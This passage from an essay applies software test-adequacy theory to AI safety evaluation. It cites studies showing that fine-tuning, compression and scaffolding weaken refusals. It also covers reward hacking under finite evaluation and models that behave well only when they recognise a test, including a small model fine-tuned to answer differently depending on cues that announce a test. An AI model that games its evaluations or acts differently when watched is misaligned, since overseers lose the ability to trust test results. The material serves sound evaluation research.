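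The same researchers fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Refusals of generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but refusals of requests for unlawful discrimination in lending fell from 8.3% to zero. The second drop may amount to only two prompts, since all the reported lending percentages are multiples of 1/24. A more informative measure is the share of responses that justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion, which rose from 67% to 96%.

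Medical fine-tuning has had mixed effects on safety. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medical version that has the same architecture and number of weights. The medical version reversed 14 of 28 correct judgements when the case description contained contradictions, and it did worse than the original on every safety measure. However, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model, UltraMedical, was safer than its base model, while three others were less safe.

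Kaplan shows that a test can easily miss this kind of drift. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful. He then tested whether the model would pass up chances to expand its own resources or access. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers, relative to a model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
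|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | –4.7 |
| 50% | –0.9 | –15.0 |
| 75% | –1.2 | –30.4 |
| 100% | –12.1 | –42.9 |

With reasoning on, the 75% model looks very close to the reference model. With reasoning off, the same weights give acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often. The reasoning setting is therefore part of P, and a company that turns reasoning off to save money has a new system to test. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately in a small model, so the numbers can't be used to predict how much drift an ordinary update would cause.

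*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined compression by comparing 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine came from the 11 versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In the worst case, refusals fell by 68 points while a standard quality score rose by 8. The three mildest formats changed refusal rates, as judged by another model, by less than 3 points in every model tested, so some compressed models do stay close to the originals on this measure. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that aggressive compression can also introduce bias. Models compressed to 3 bits showed bias on 6% to 21% of the test items on which they had previously been unbiased.

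Changing a model's prompts or workflow can change its safety scores even when its weights stay the same. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps. Two scaffolds changed the average score by less than 2 points. The third, map-reduce, splits a task among several calls to the model and combines the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, partly because it dropped the answer options of multiple-choice questions from most of the calls, which turned them into a different kind of question. The drop shows that the direct scores don't carry over to map-reduce, but it doesn't prove that the models became less safe. The averages also hid opposite effects on different models. On questions that test for flattery, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's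 score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Sometimes a model changes without the user knowing. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested the same ChatGPT-5 endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its balance of good and bad behaviour had reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safe-encoding test the next. The paper suggests that the model was silently changed, but one failure could also be chance. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements in which running each item once missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed, so single runs can miss real drift as well as falsely indicate it.

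Evaluators also cannot safely assume that an announced upgrade will behave as well as the model it replaces. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, although several changes were within sampling noise.

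### A sorting routine that only receives sorted data

The antidecomposition axiom requires that, for some program and component, an adequate test set for the program does not adequately test the component. Weyuker imagined a program containing a sorting routine that only ever receives data already in order. If the routine were broken and returned every list unchanged, the program would still pass all its tests, even exhaustive ones. Anyone who then reused the routine in another program would discover the fault.

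Branch coverage violates this axiom. The routine's branches are also branches of the program, so tests that cover all of the program's branches cover the routine's too. Branch coverage also leaves this program with no adequate test set, because the branch that swaps two numbers can never run inside it. Counting only the branches that can run solves both problems, because the swap branch then counts when the routine is tested alone but not when it is tested as part of the program.

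An AI model behind an input filter is in the same position as the sorting routine. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to trick the office agent into leaking data, the filter blocks 990, and none of the attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, the product's leak rate under such attacks is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the model itself faced only ten attempts, and ten clean runs are compatible with a leak rate of up to 26%. Those ten may also differ from the other 990, since the filter let them through. The result supports a claim about the product as long as the filter stays the same. It offers little reassurance to a customer who buys access to the model without the filter, or to the company if attackers learn to get past it.

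Kirgis and colleagues measured how a product's behaviour differed from that of its model. They held 20-turn conversations about delusions and conspiracy theories with two ChatGPT models, through both the chat website and the developer interface, or API. Human graders scored the replies. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the website, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. Adequate tests of the website would therefore have been poor evidence about the API. The researchers assumed, based on OpenAI's documentation, that both used the same underlying model. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference, with more negative behaviour on the website, so tests of the API would have made the product look better than it was.

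### Parts that pass separately and fail together

The anticomposition axiom covers that reverse inference, from parts to a whole. Under it, tests that are adequate for each of two programs may still be inadequate for the two run in sequence. Weyuker argued that without this axiom, testers could stop once they had tested the smallest modules and never test them together. Her example for path coverage uses these two programs and the test set {10, 11}:

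```
P: if x < 11 then x := 0 else x := 1
Q: if x = 0 then x := 0 else x := 1
```

The inputs 10 and 11 cover both paths through P, and the resulting outputs, 0 and 1, cover both paths through Q. Running P and then Q combines these into four paths, of which the tests cover only two. The other two can never run, because P turns every number below 11 into 0 and every other number into 1. The example satisfies the axiom, even though no failure could occur on the untested paths.

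Another of her examples is more convincing. It uses the strict criterion mentioned above, under which the tests must distinguish a program from nearly all others that are no larger:

```
P: if x < 1 then x := 0
Q: if x < 2 then x := 1 else x := 4
```

The test set {–1, 0, 1, 2, 4} is adequate for P, and P's outputs on it, {0, 1, 2, 4}, are adequate for Q. Together, P and Q turn every number below 2 into 1 and every other number into 4. A different program of the same combined size also turns numbers below 2 into 1, but doubles 2 and leaves larger numbers unchanged. The two programs agree on all five tests, but for the input 3, the combination of P and Q outputs 4 and the other program outputs 3. The combined program is larger than either part, so the tests have to rule out more alternatives.

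A model and a tool can fail together in a similar way. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to forward financial results to "the billing head". The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the file to the contractor because he is listed first. The search tool may have passed all its tests, since returning every match is correct. The model may also have passed all its tests, if the searches in them returned only one person. The leak occurs only when the model gets an ambiguous search result and is about to send something.

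*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal separately may be able to reach it together, if neither has all the abilities the goal requires. For instance, one agent may be able to read customer files but not send email, while another can send email but not read the files. The paper describes its counterexample as deliberately minimal, and the theorem doesn't show how often real systems fail this way. But it does mean that showing each agent is harmless on its own isn't enough to show that the combination is safe.

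Updates can create such combinations one component at a time. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) compares this to feature interaction in ordinary software, where features that work separately conflict when combined. It cites warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic that hidden instructions in outside content do more damage when the agent reading them also has powerful tools. For example, an agent might be acceptable with either a web reader or a mail tool, but not with both.

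### Failures that a benchmark misses

Chen and colleagues built a system called SafeAudit to estimate how much unsafe behaviour a benchmark leaves untested. It works in four steps:

1. For each case in the benchmark, a language model writes a rule, beginning with MUST or MUST NOT, that would have prevented the failure.
2. An algorithm selects a small set of rules that covers the benchmark's cases, and a person removes duplicates. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this left between 7 and 20 rules per environment.
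3. A language model lists sequences of tool calls in which something could go wrong, such as an ambiguous search or outdated information, and turns them into new test cases.
4. The researchers add the rules to the agent's system prompt one by one, rerun the new cases, and remove each case once a judge labels it safe.

Cases that are still unsafe after the last rule count as uncovered. The rules are meant to contain what a developer could have learned from the benchmark, so the benchmark didn't prepare the developer for any failure that remains.

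The main experiment used three benchmarks, each with four environments, such as email, health and online shopping. SafeAudit generated 500 cases for each of the 12 environments and tried them on three agents. The table shows the average share of cases left uncovered.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
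| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues summarise the result as more than 20% residual unsafe behaviour. The average over all 36 combinations of agent and environment is 31%, but 17 are below 20%, including all 12 for AgentHarm. In a further test on five environments, GPT-5's uncovered rates ranged from 6.6% to 13.4%, and Qwen3-32B's from 27.8% to 46.4%. How much a benchmark misses therefore depends on the agent as well as the benchmark, which supports Weyuker's view that adequacy depends on the program, P.

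These percentages don't measure how often ordinary tasks go wrong, or what share of all possible failures the benchmark misses. The generator was instructed to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block, which raises the uncovered rate. Removing a case after a single safe run tends to lower it. The email environment had 12 rules, and if the agent's behaviour varies between runs, a case that fails 90% of the time has only a 28% chance of failing 12 times in a row.

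The generator and the judge are both language models. The generator can only propose failures that it can describe, and the judge can mislabel results. When the researchers replaced their usual judge, a small model trained for the task, with GPT-4.1, the uncovered rate for GPT-4o-mini in the email environment fell from 56.4% to 45.8%. SafeAudit found more than the baseline method under both judges. Its finding that benchmarks have gaps is therefore more secure than any estimate of how large those gaps are, and a low uncovered rate wouldn't show that a benchmark was complete.

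### What to run again after a change

Anticomposition and antidecomposition carry over most directly to AI systems. They need only a whole with parts, and an agent made of a model, tools and filters has both. The general multiple change axiom also holds, but it adds little because it treats all models with the same architecture alike. The equivalent change properties are the hardest to apply, since nobody can establish by testing that two language models agree on every input. Each has consequences for the office agent:

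| Change | What the company can keep | What it should run |
|---|---|---|
| New, fine-tuned or compressed model | The old scenarios, but not their results | All the old scenarios, plus new ones |
| New system prompt or reasoning setting | The old scenarios, but not their results | The same, in the exact configuration that users will get |
| Looser input filter | Results for requests that already reached the model | Requests that the old filter blocked |
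| New tool | The old scenarios, but not their results | The old scenarios, plus tasks that combine the new tool with each old one |

The number of tool combinations grows quickly as tools are added. The agent's three tools can follow one another in six ordered pairs, and a calendar tool adds six more. The old email tests also need rerunning. A typical agent reads descriptions of all its tools before each task, so the new tool changes the prompt even when the task doesn't involve a calendar.

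*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed regression suite that runs automatically whenever the model version, prompt template, retrieval method or document collection changes. *RADE* adds a fresh set of tests to the fixed one. Fresh tests are needed because old ones become less informative once developers have used them to make repairs. Fresh tests can also reveal problems the update introduced elsewhere.

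The company can safely keep old results when it knows from how the system is built that a change cannot affect them. Suppose it fixes a bug in the code that uploads files to the web form. If neither the model's prompt nor the email tests involve that code, the email results still stand, and the company can check this by reading a few lines of ordinary code. No comparable check exists for a change to the weights, because every task uses them.

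## Whether the axioms and subsumption pick out criteria that find more failures

The axioms describe how a sensible criterion behaves when testers add tests, change a program or combine its parts. None of them is about finding faults. Weyuker hoped they would reveal the strengths and weaknesses of existing criteria, and she scored five criteria against them. A high score would be more useful if it also meant that a criterion finds more failures. Subsumption, the other common way to rank criteria, would also be more useful if higher-ranked criteria found more failures.

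### Five criteria scored against eight axioms

Three of the five criteria are structural and require the tests to run every statement, every branch or every path in a program. Mutation adequacy requires the tests to expose small planted changes. Modified size adequacy, the strict criterion from the anticomposition example, requires the tests to distinguish the program from nearly all others that are no larger.

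| Axiom | Statement | Branch | Path | Mutation | Modified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Non-exhaustive applicability | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inadequate empty set | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Antiextensionality | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| General multiple change | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
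| Antidecomposition | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Anticomposition | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All five criteria satisfy the same five axioms, so only applicability, antidecomposition and anticomposition separate them. Statement and branch coverage get the same score, although branch coverage is stricter. Mutation adequacy satisfies every axiom only because Weyuker ignored the correctness condition in its original definition. Modified size adequacy is the only one that also has all her optional properties, but it would be very hard to use because a tester would have to rule out an enormous number of alternative programs.

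The scores also depend on details of the definitions. If statement and branch coverage count only statements and branches that can run, both score seven, although this restriction makes no difference for a program without dead code. When Zweben and Gourlay reanalysed the testing strategies with more consistent definitions, the strategies tended to do better than Weyuker had reported.

### An absurd criterion that satisfies every axiom

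According to Zhu and colleagues, both Hamlet and Zweben and Gourlay questioned in 1989 whether the axioms could usefully compare criteria, since they could not tell most of them apart. Weyuker had already strengthened the list a year earlier, in *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria*, to rule out "unsuitable notions of adequacy". Besides the renaming property, under which variable names make no difference, she added two axioms:

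- Complexity: for every number n, some program has an adequate test set of n tests but none of n – 1.
- Statement coverage: every adequate test set runs every statement that can run.

These two exclude Gödel adequacy, even in the variant that standardises variable names, because a single test always satisfies it and that test may skip most of the program. But the *constant rule* is just as silly and still satisfies all eleven axioms. It sets a minimum number of inputs, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the constants in the program, plus 1. A test set is adequate if it contains at least that many different inputs, or every input if there are fewer, and runs every statement that can run.

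| Axiom | Why the constant rule satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Applicability | The exhaustive test set is always adequate. |
| Non-exhaustive applicability | `output x` has no constants, so one input is enough. |
| Monotonicity | Extra tests never reduce the number of inputs or the coverage. |
| Inadequate empty set | Every program needs at least one input. |
| Antiextensionality | `output x` and `output x + 3 – 3` are equivalent, but one needs 1 input and the other 7. |
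| General multiple change | `output x + 1` needs 2 inputs and `output x + 9` needs 10. |
| Antidecomposition | Any 4 inputs are adequate for `x := 0; x := x + 3`, but only the value 0 reaches the second statement, which needs 4 values when tested alone. |
| Anticomposition | The inputs 0 to 3 are adequate for `x := x + 2`, and the resulting outputs are adequate for `x := x + 3`, but the two in sequence need 6 inputs. |
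| Renaming | Names affect neither the constants nor the coverage. |
| Complexity | A program that adds the constant n – 1 to its input needs exactly n inputs. |
| Statement coverage | The rule includes this requirement. |

The constant rule has a perfect score, but the number of tests it requires has nothing to do with risk. Suppose a shop's program makes shipping free for orders of at least 50 dollars, and its only constants are 50 and 0. The rule requires 51 test inputs, or 5,001 if the programmer rewrites the amounts in cents. The mistyped message program contains no numbers, so one approved message to an outsider, which runs all five lines, is an adequate test set under the rule even though it misses the fault.

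### What the axioms can still do

Weyuker presented her axioms as properties that any program-based criterion should have. On this reading they are minimum conditions, so a bad criterion that meets them, such as the constant rule, does not count against them. The axioms have also led to better criteria. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers found that a family of criteria from 1985, which follow variables through a program, violated the applicability axiom. Frankl and Weyuker redefined these criteria in 1988 so that testers could always meet them.

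This defence works, but it requires accepting the critics' main point. Minimum conditions can disqualify a criterion, but they can't help a company choose between two that qualify.

Another reply is to make the axioms harder to satisfy. Five of the original eight require only a single example, such as one pair of equivalent programs that need different tests, and almost any criterion can supply one. It would be more informative to count how often a criterion requires different tests, and how often those tests turn out to matter. Kadadekar's study of compressed models can illustrate this. Nine of its 51 versions hid a sharp drop in refusals, and seven of those nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. Compare three rules for deciding which versions need extra safety tests:

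| Rule | Hidden drops flagged, out of 9 | Other versions flagged, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Every version | 9 | 42 |
| AWQ and GPTQ versions | 7 | 4 |
| Versions whose weight file has an odd checksum | about half | about half |

One example is enough to show that the last two rules treat models of the same shape differently, so the counts can distinguish between these rules but the general multiple change axiom cannot. The counts would be more convincing on new models, since the AWQ and GPTQ rule comes from the same data it is scored on here.

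Zhu and colleagues report that a 1995 analysis combined some of Weyuker's axioms with an earlier, more specific set of properties for criteria based on a program's branches and loops. The combined set distinguished between criteria with subtle differences and favoured one based on combinations of cycles. However, this still ranks criteria by how well they match researchers' intuitions, not by how many faults they find.

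### Ranking criteria by subsumption

Most theoretical comparisons of criteria use subsumption instead. Criterion A subsumes criterion B if, for every program and specification, every test set that is adequate under A is also adequate under B. Path coverage subsumes branch coverage, because every branch lies on some path. Branch coverage in turn subsumes statement coverage. Both relations still hold if the criteria require covering only the paths, branches and statements that can run, since a branch that can run lies on a path that can run. Zhu and colleagues note that some other relations between criteria no longer hold after this change.

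Many criteria are incomparable, meaning that neither subsumes the other. In *Evaluating Coverage Based Testing*, Gaston and Seifert show this with a decision that depends on two conditions. For the office agent, this could be a line of code that sends a file only if the user has asked for it and a manager has approved it. *Condition coverage* requires each condition to be true in some test and false in some test. Two tests can satisfy it, one with a request but no approval and one with approval but no request. Neither test sends the file, so they take only one of the two branches. Tests can also satisfy branch coverage without making each condition both true and false. *Decision condition coverage* requires both condition coverage and branch coverage, so it subsumes each of them.

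Subsumption doesn't necessarily rank criteria by quality, because its definition doesn't mention faults. TU Delft's *Criteria subsumption*, a page from a software testing course, gives the order from path to line coverage but says that research hasn't conclusively shown which criteria are more effective at finding bugs.

### How a stricter criterion can find less

*A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1993) proves that subsumption does not guarantee better fault detection. For example, suppose there are only two scenarios, *a* and *b*, and a system fails only in *b*. Rule A requires a test of *a*, while rule B requires a test of either scenario. Any test set that satisfies rule A also satisfies rule B, so A subsumes B. But if testers run one test, chosen at random from those the rule allows, they find the failure with probability 1/2 under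 rule B and never find it under rule A.

For a more realistic case, suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" in the code that sends files, so that either a request or an approval is enough to send a file.

| Smallest test sets | Condition coverage | Decision condition coverage | Finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested and approved; neither | adequate | adequate | no |
| Requested only; approved only | adequate | not adequate | yes |

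A tester who picks at random between the two smallest sets that satisfy condition coverage again has a 1/2 probability of finding the fault. Only the first set satisfies the stricter criterion, and it misses the fault, so the probability is again 0.

MC/DC, which is stricter still, requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three tests satisfy it here and always find this fault: one with both conditions true, one with only the request true, and one with only the approval true. According to Gaston and Seifert, MC/DC needs between n + 1 and 2n tests for n conditions, while testing every combination can take 2^n. For ten conditions, that is at most 20 tests instead of 1,024.

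### When a stricter criterion is guaranteed to help

Frankl and Weyuker looked for a relation that does guarantee better detection. They considered criteria that sort inputs into classes, which may overlap, and require at least one test from each. If class i contains d_i inputs, of which m_i cause a failure, and the tester draws one input at random from each of k classes, the chance of finding at least one failure is

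1 – (1 – m₁/d₁)(1 – m₂/d₂) … (1 – m_k/d_k).

Criterion A *properly covers* criterion B if each of B's classes is the union of some of A's classes, and these unions together use no class of A more times than it appears in A's list. Then a test set drawn this way under A is at least as likely to find a failure as one drawn under B. This is easiest to see when A splits one of B's classes into parts that don't overlap. At least one part must have a failure rate as high as the whole class, so a draw from that part is at least as likely to find a failure as B's draw, and the draws from the other parts can't lower that chance.

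In the two-scenario example, rule B has the class {a, b}, but rule A has only {a}, so rule A does not properly cover rule B. A rule that requires testing both a and b does properly cover rule B, and it always finds the failure.

For the office agent, the full criterion, which requires all twelve scenario types, subsumes the pair criterion but does not properly cover it. Each type belongs to three of the 16 pairs, so building the pairs out of types would mean counting every type three times, which the limit on counting forbids. Suppose the agent leaks in only one of the twelve types. If the testers write one random scenario for each class, the full criterion produces 12 tests and the pair criterion produces 16.

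| Leak rate within the one bad type | Full criterion finds a leak | Pair criterion finds a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 83.3% |

The weaker criterion does better until the leak rate within the bad type reaches about 63%, because its four extra tests give it more chances to hit a rare leak. Testers would normally let one test count for several pairs, which removes this advantage. But the example shows that a ranking can depend on how failures are distributed, which nobody knows in advance.

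Hierons makes this dependence explicit in *Comparing Test Sets and Criteria in the Presence of Hypotheses*. He starts with the strictest possible comparison, in which criterion A is at least as strong as criterion B if, whenever some test set adequate under B reveals that a program is faulty, every test set adequate under A does too. He points out that this definition makes all monotonic criteria that testers can actually meet incomparable. The reason resembles Weyuker's argument against the correctness condition. If a faulty program passes some test set adequate under A, a tester can take any test set adequate under B and add an input that makes the program fail. By monotonicity the larger set is still adequate under B, and it reveals the fault, so A is not at least as strong as B.

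Hierons proposes stating an assumption about the system and comparing criteria only under that assumption. One such assumption, the uniformity hypothesis, is that if any input in a class causes a failure, all of them do. If it held for the twelve scenario types, one test of each would show whether the agent leaks, and the full criterion would be the right choice. Angell and colleagues' evidence on reworded prompts suggests that it does not hold for language models. An evaluator who says that one criterion is stronger than another should therefore state what they assume about how failures cluster.

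Proper coverage has still produced useful results for ordinary software. In *Provable improvements on branch testing* (1993), Frankl and Weyuker compared branch testing with criteria based on how variables are used, small changes planted in the code, or the conditions within branches. Most of these criteria are guaranteed to detect faults better than branch testing on two probabilistic measures, but some criteria can do worse than others that take much less effort to meet.

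### When testers don't know the criterion

Zhu (1996), in *A formal analysis of the subsume relation between software test adequacy criteria*, found that the guarantee depends on whether the testers know the criterion. In the "prior" scenario, they write tests to satisfy it. In the "posterior" scenario, they write tests without knowing it, and someone else uses it only to decide when they can stop. Zhu proved that in the posterior scenario, a criterion that subsumes another is guaranteed to be at least as good at detection, in both the chance of finding a fault and the expected number of errors exposed.

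The idea of the proof is to apply both criteria to the same stream of tests. The stricter criterion cannot be met before the weaker one, so testers who stop when they meet the stricter one have seen every failure they would have seen by stopping at the weaker one.

Suppose the testers draw scenario a or b at random each time. Rule B stops them after one test, so they find the failure with probability 1/2. Rule A stops them at the first a, so they miss the failure only if they draw a first. The probability of finding it is again 1/2, whereas it was 0 when they knew the rule. The stricter rule A is therefore no worse at finding the failure, but it takes two tests on average instead of one, and exposes an average of one failing run instead of half a run.

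Experiments also have difficulty separating strictness from the amount of testing. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) built 100 test sets for code coverage and 100 for mutation adequacy for each of 231 real faults in Java programs. The mutation-adequate sets found more faults on average, but they were also substantially larger. An earlier study of 250 projects found that statement coverage strongly predicts how many planted faults a test set detects, but another, of five projects, found that most of the correlation disappears among test sets of equal size. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues argue that holding size fixed by drawing random test sets is unrealistic, because a criterion partly determines how many tests people write.

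A 1993 experiment, summarised by Zhu and colleagues, used nine small programs to compare branch coverage with a criterion that tracks variables. The variable-tracking criterion was more effective for five programs, and for four of those it was still more effective when the test sets were similar in size. However, its coverage score was a poor guide to how well the tests detected failures until the score rose above 97%. Graded measures can therefore mislead, because an evaluation that raises its coverage from 60% to 90% may be no more likely to find a failure.

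### Developers who know how they will be judged

Few AI developers are in Zhu's posterior scenario. A developer who samples real conversations, as OpenAI did, comes close, because the sampling doesn't depend on any list of scenario types. More often, the people who write the tests and the people who train the model both know the criterion, so the people who train the model can change it to suit the criterion. Neither Zhu nor Frankl and Weyuker considered this problem; their theorems compare criteria on a fixed program.

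Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this kind of adaptation in AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Their model has an agent dividing limited effort among N qualities, of which the evaluation measures only K. Each quality i has a true importance w_i to the designer, and each measured one also has a weight r_i in the evaluation. The agent acts as if the importance of quality i were

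- λr_i + (1 – λ)w_i if the evaluation measures it,
- (1 – λ)w_i if it does not.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the designer would want, and usually puts in less.

Suppose the company cares equally about leaks by email and through the file share, but the evaluation measures only email. With λ = 0.5 and all the weights equal to 1, the agent values email safety at 1 and file-share safety at 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort 80 to 20, although the company wanted an even split. Compared with that split, file-share safety drops by 37%, but the evaluation shows only the 26% improvement in email safety.

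The model adapts work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort towards tasks that are easy to measure. It therefore applies at least as naturally to a development team with a release date and a list of tests to pass. The training experiment by Kutasov and colleagues fits the pattern, because training on scenarios that resembled the tests improved results on the tests but not on the separate audits.

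Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse. Each new tool adds a quality of its own and may interact with every existing tool. If all pairs interact, T tools produce at least T(T + 1)/2 qualities. Suppose evaluators can afford to measure three qualities per tool:

| Tools | Qualities | Measured | Share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| 10 | 55 | 30 | 55% |
| 20 | 210 | 60 | 29% |
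| 100 | 5,050 | 300 | 6% |

The share approaches zero unless the evaluation budget grows with the square of the number of tools. The number of runs doesn't have to grow this fast, because one test can cover several interactions, as when six tests covered 16 pairs. But someone still has to decide what counts as a failure for each interaction and check for it.

The model provides only limited evidence because its central result follows almost directly from the assumption that the agent gives unmeasured qualities less weight, and Wang and Huang report no experiments. They acknowledge that the effect shrinks when qualities are linked. For example, an agent that learns to ask permission before emailing may also ask before sharing a file. In response to one objection, they argue that a single overall score cannot solve the problem because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This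 conflicts with their own formulas, in which the evaluation already adds the measured qualities into one total. If that total included every quality at its true importance, the distortion would vanish, so the score needs to respond to each kind of failure but can still be a single number.

The two-scenario example shows what an evaluator can do about this. Suppose the system now fails in both a and b, and the developer has time to fix only one before the evaluation. The table gives the chance that the evaluation finds the remaining failure under each rule, depending on who picks the test.

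| | Rule A: test a | Rule B: test either | Test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer picks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Evaluator draws at random | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Under rule A the developer fixes a, and it makes no difference who runs the test. Under rule B a random draw by the evaluator helps only if the developer cannot predict it. A criterion that names exact scenarios therefore gives the least protection. An evaluator can publish the scenario types, so that others can criticise them, and draw the concrete scenarios only after the developer has stopped changing the system. Those draws also match the random selection that Frankl and Weyuker's guarantee assumes.

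Random draws cannot cover scenario types missing from the published list, which are the ones the model predicts developers will neglect. An evaluator could keep some types secret, but then outsiders couldn't check that they are reasonable or that the evaluator chose them before seeing the results. Depositing the secret types with a third party before testing and publishing them afterwards would address both concerns. But each secret type works only once, because the next developer will have read it.

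## Testing a model that can recognise a test

If an evaluator draws the scenarios after development ends, the developer can't prepare the model for them. But the model may still recognise during a run that it is being tested. If the office agent follows the rule only when it recognises a test, a clean result is poor evidence of how it will treat real customer files.

### What the classical axioms take for granted

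Weyuker's axioms treat a program as a function whose output P(t) depends only on the input t, not on who enters it or why. So when a tester enters an unapproved message to an outsider, the tester learns what the program will do when an employee enters the same message.

An ordinary program can get around this if someone writes it that way. Suppose testers always use dummy addresses ending in "@example.com", and a programmer adds line 5 to the correct message program:

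```
1  input recipient, approved
2  send := yes
3  if recipient is outside the company then
4      send := approved
5  if recipient does not end in "@example.com" then send := yes
6  output send
```

This program holds back unapproved messages to outsiders in every test and sends them all in real use. Branch coverage gives some protection, because it requires a test that takes the "then" branch of line 5, and that test needs a real address. A neural network has no such line that a criterion could require tests to execute.

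Apart from chance, a language model's output depends only on its input, which includes the system prompt, file names, tool responses and earlier messages. Two scenarios that a test plan lists as the same type, such as email tasks with a goal conflict, can differ in dozens of details, some of which suggest that the scenario is a test. Here, evaluation awareness means that a model's behaviour depends on such signs. Many studies use the term for recognising a test, so their figures may include cases where the model recognised the test but behaved no differently.

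### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what an evaluator can infer about such a model from its behaviour. He uses four terms:

- The evaluation regime E is a finite test protocol, such as a benchmark. It can produce only a limited set of interactions, H_E.
- The cue Z is any information available to the model that correlates with the regime. It doesn't have to identify tests reliably.
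- A hypothesis describes how the model acts in every possible interaction, given the cue.
- The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that predicts the same test data as the true one.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour only in H_E, that the possible hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on the cue, and that two hypotheses agree throughout H_E but disagree elsewhere. It follows that no behavioural test under E can tell those two hypotheses apart.

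The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's actions, averaged over the values of the cue. Both hypotheses give the same action probabilities throughout H_E, so they give every transcript the same probability, and no rule based only on transcripts can distinguish them. For the office agent, the hypotheses might be "never leaks" and "leaks only when nothing suggests a test". Any number of clean runs in recognisable tests would fit both equally well.

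Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross lava by a bridge. In the tests the bridge always has guardrails, but in use it has them only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when the guardrails are missing. He ran each for 100,000 episodes under both conditions.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
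| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The tests cannot separate the two agents. A single layout without guardrails, though, would have exposed the second agent about 97% of the time.

### What the theorem adds

Testers have known since Dijkstra that a finite test cannot establish what a program does on untried inputs. The theorem's third assumption nearly states its conclusion, and the proof does not need a cue. Santos-Grueiro himself writes that the existence of such hypotheses follows directly from the finite reach of testing.

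Drawing tests at random from real tasks, the usual statistical remedy, doesn't work if the tests carry a cue that real tasks lack. The untried inputs then differ systematically from the tested ones, and more runs of the same kind don't help. A follow-up paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), adds that more varied and more adversarial tests may only shift failures into situations that don't look like tests.

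The first paper also gives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and use. If the cue carries I nats of information about which of the two the model is in, and both are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ by at most √(2I). A cue that is right 55% of the time carries about 0.005 nats, so the agent's leak rates in tests and in use can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

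That cue is weak, but a gap of 10 percentage points is far too large for a company that wants to rule out a leak rate of 0.01%. To keep the gap to 0.01 points, the cue could be right at most 50.005% of the time. Weak cues can also add up over a long task, according to the follow-up. A majority vote among 100 independent cues, each right 55% of the time, is right about 84% of the time. Disguising tests is still worthwhile, but it won't by itself support a claim about very rare harms.

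### A model trained to respond to the cue

To show that a real language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to output one of two harmless labels, "refuse" if the system prompt announced a test and "comply" if it announced real use. On new requests with the same announcements, the model chose the right label every time. He then reworded the announcements without changing their meaning.

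| Reworded announcement | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test (1,440 cases) | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Real use (1,440 cases) | 501 | 1 | 938 |

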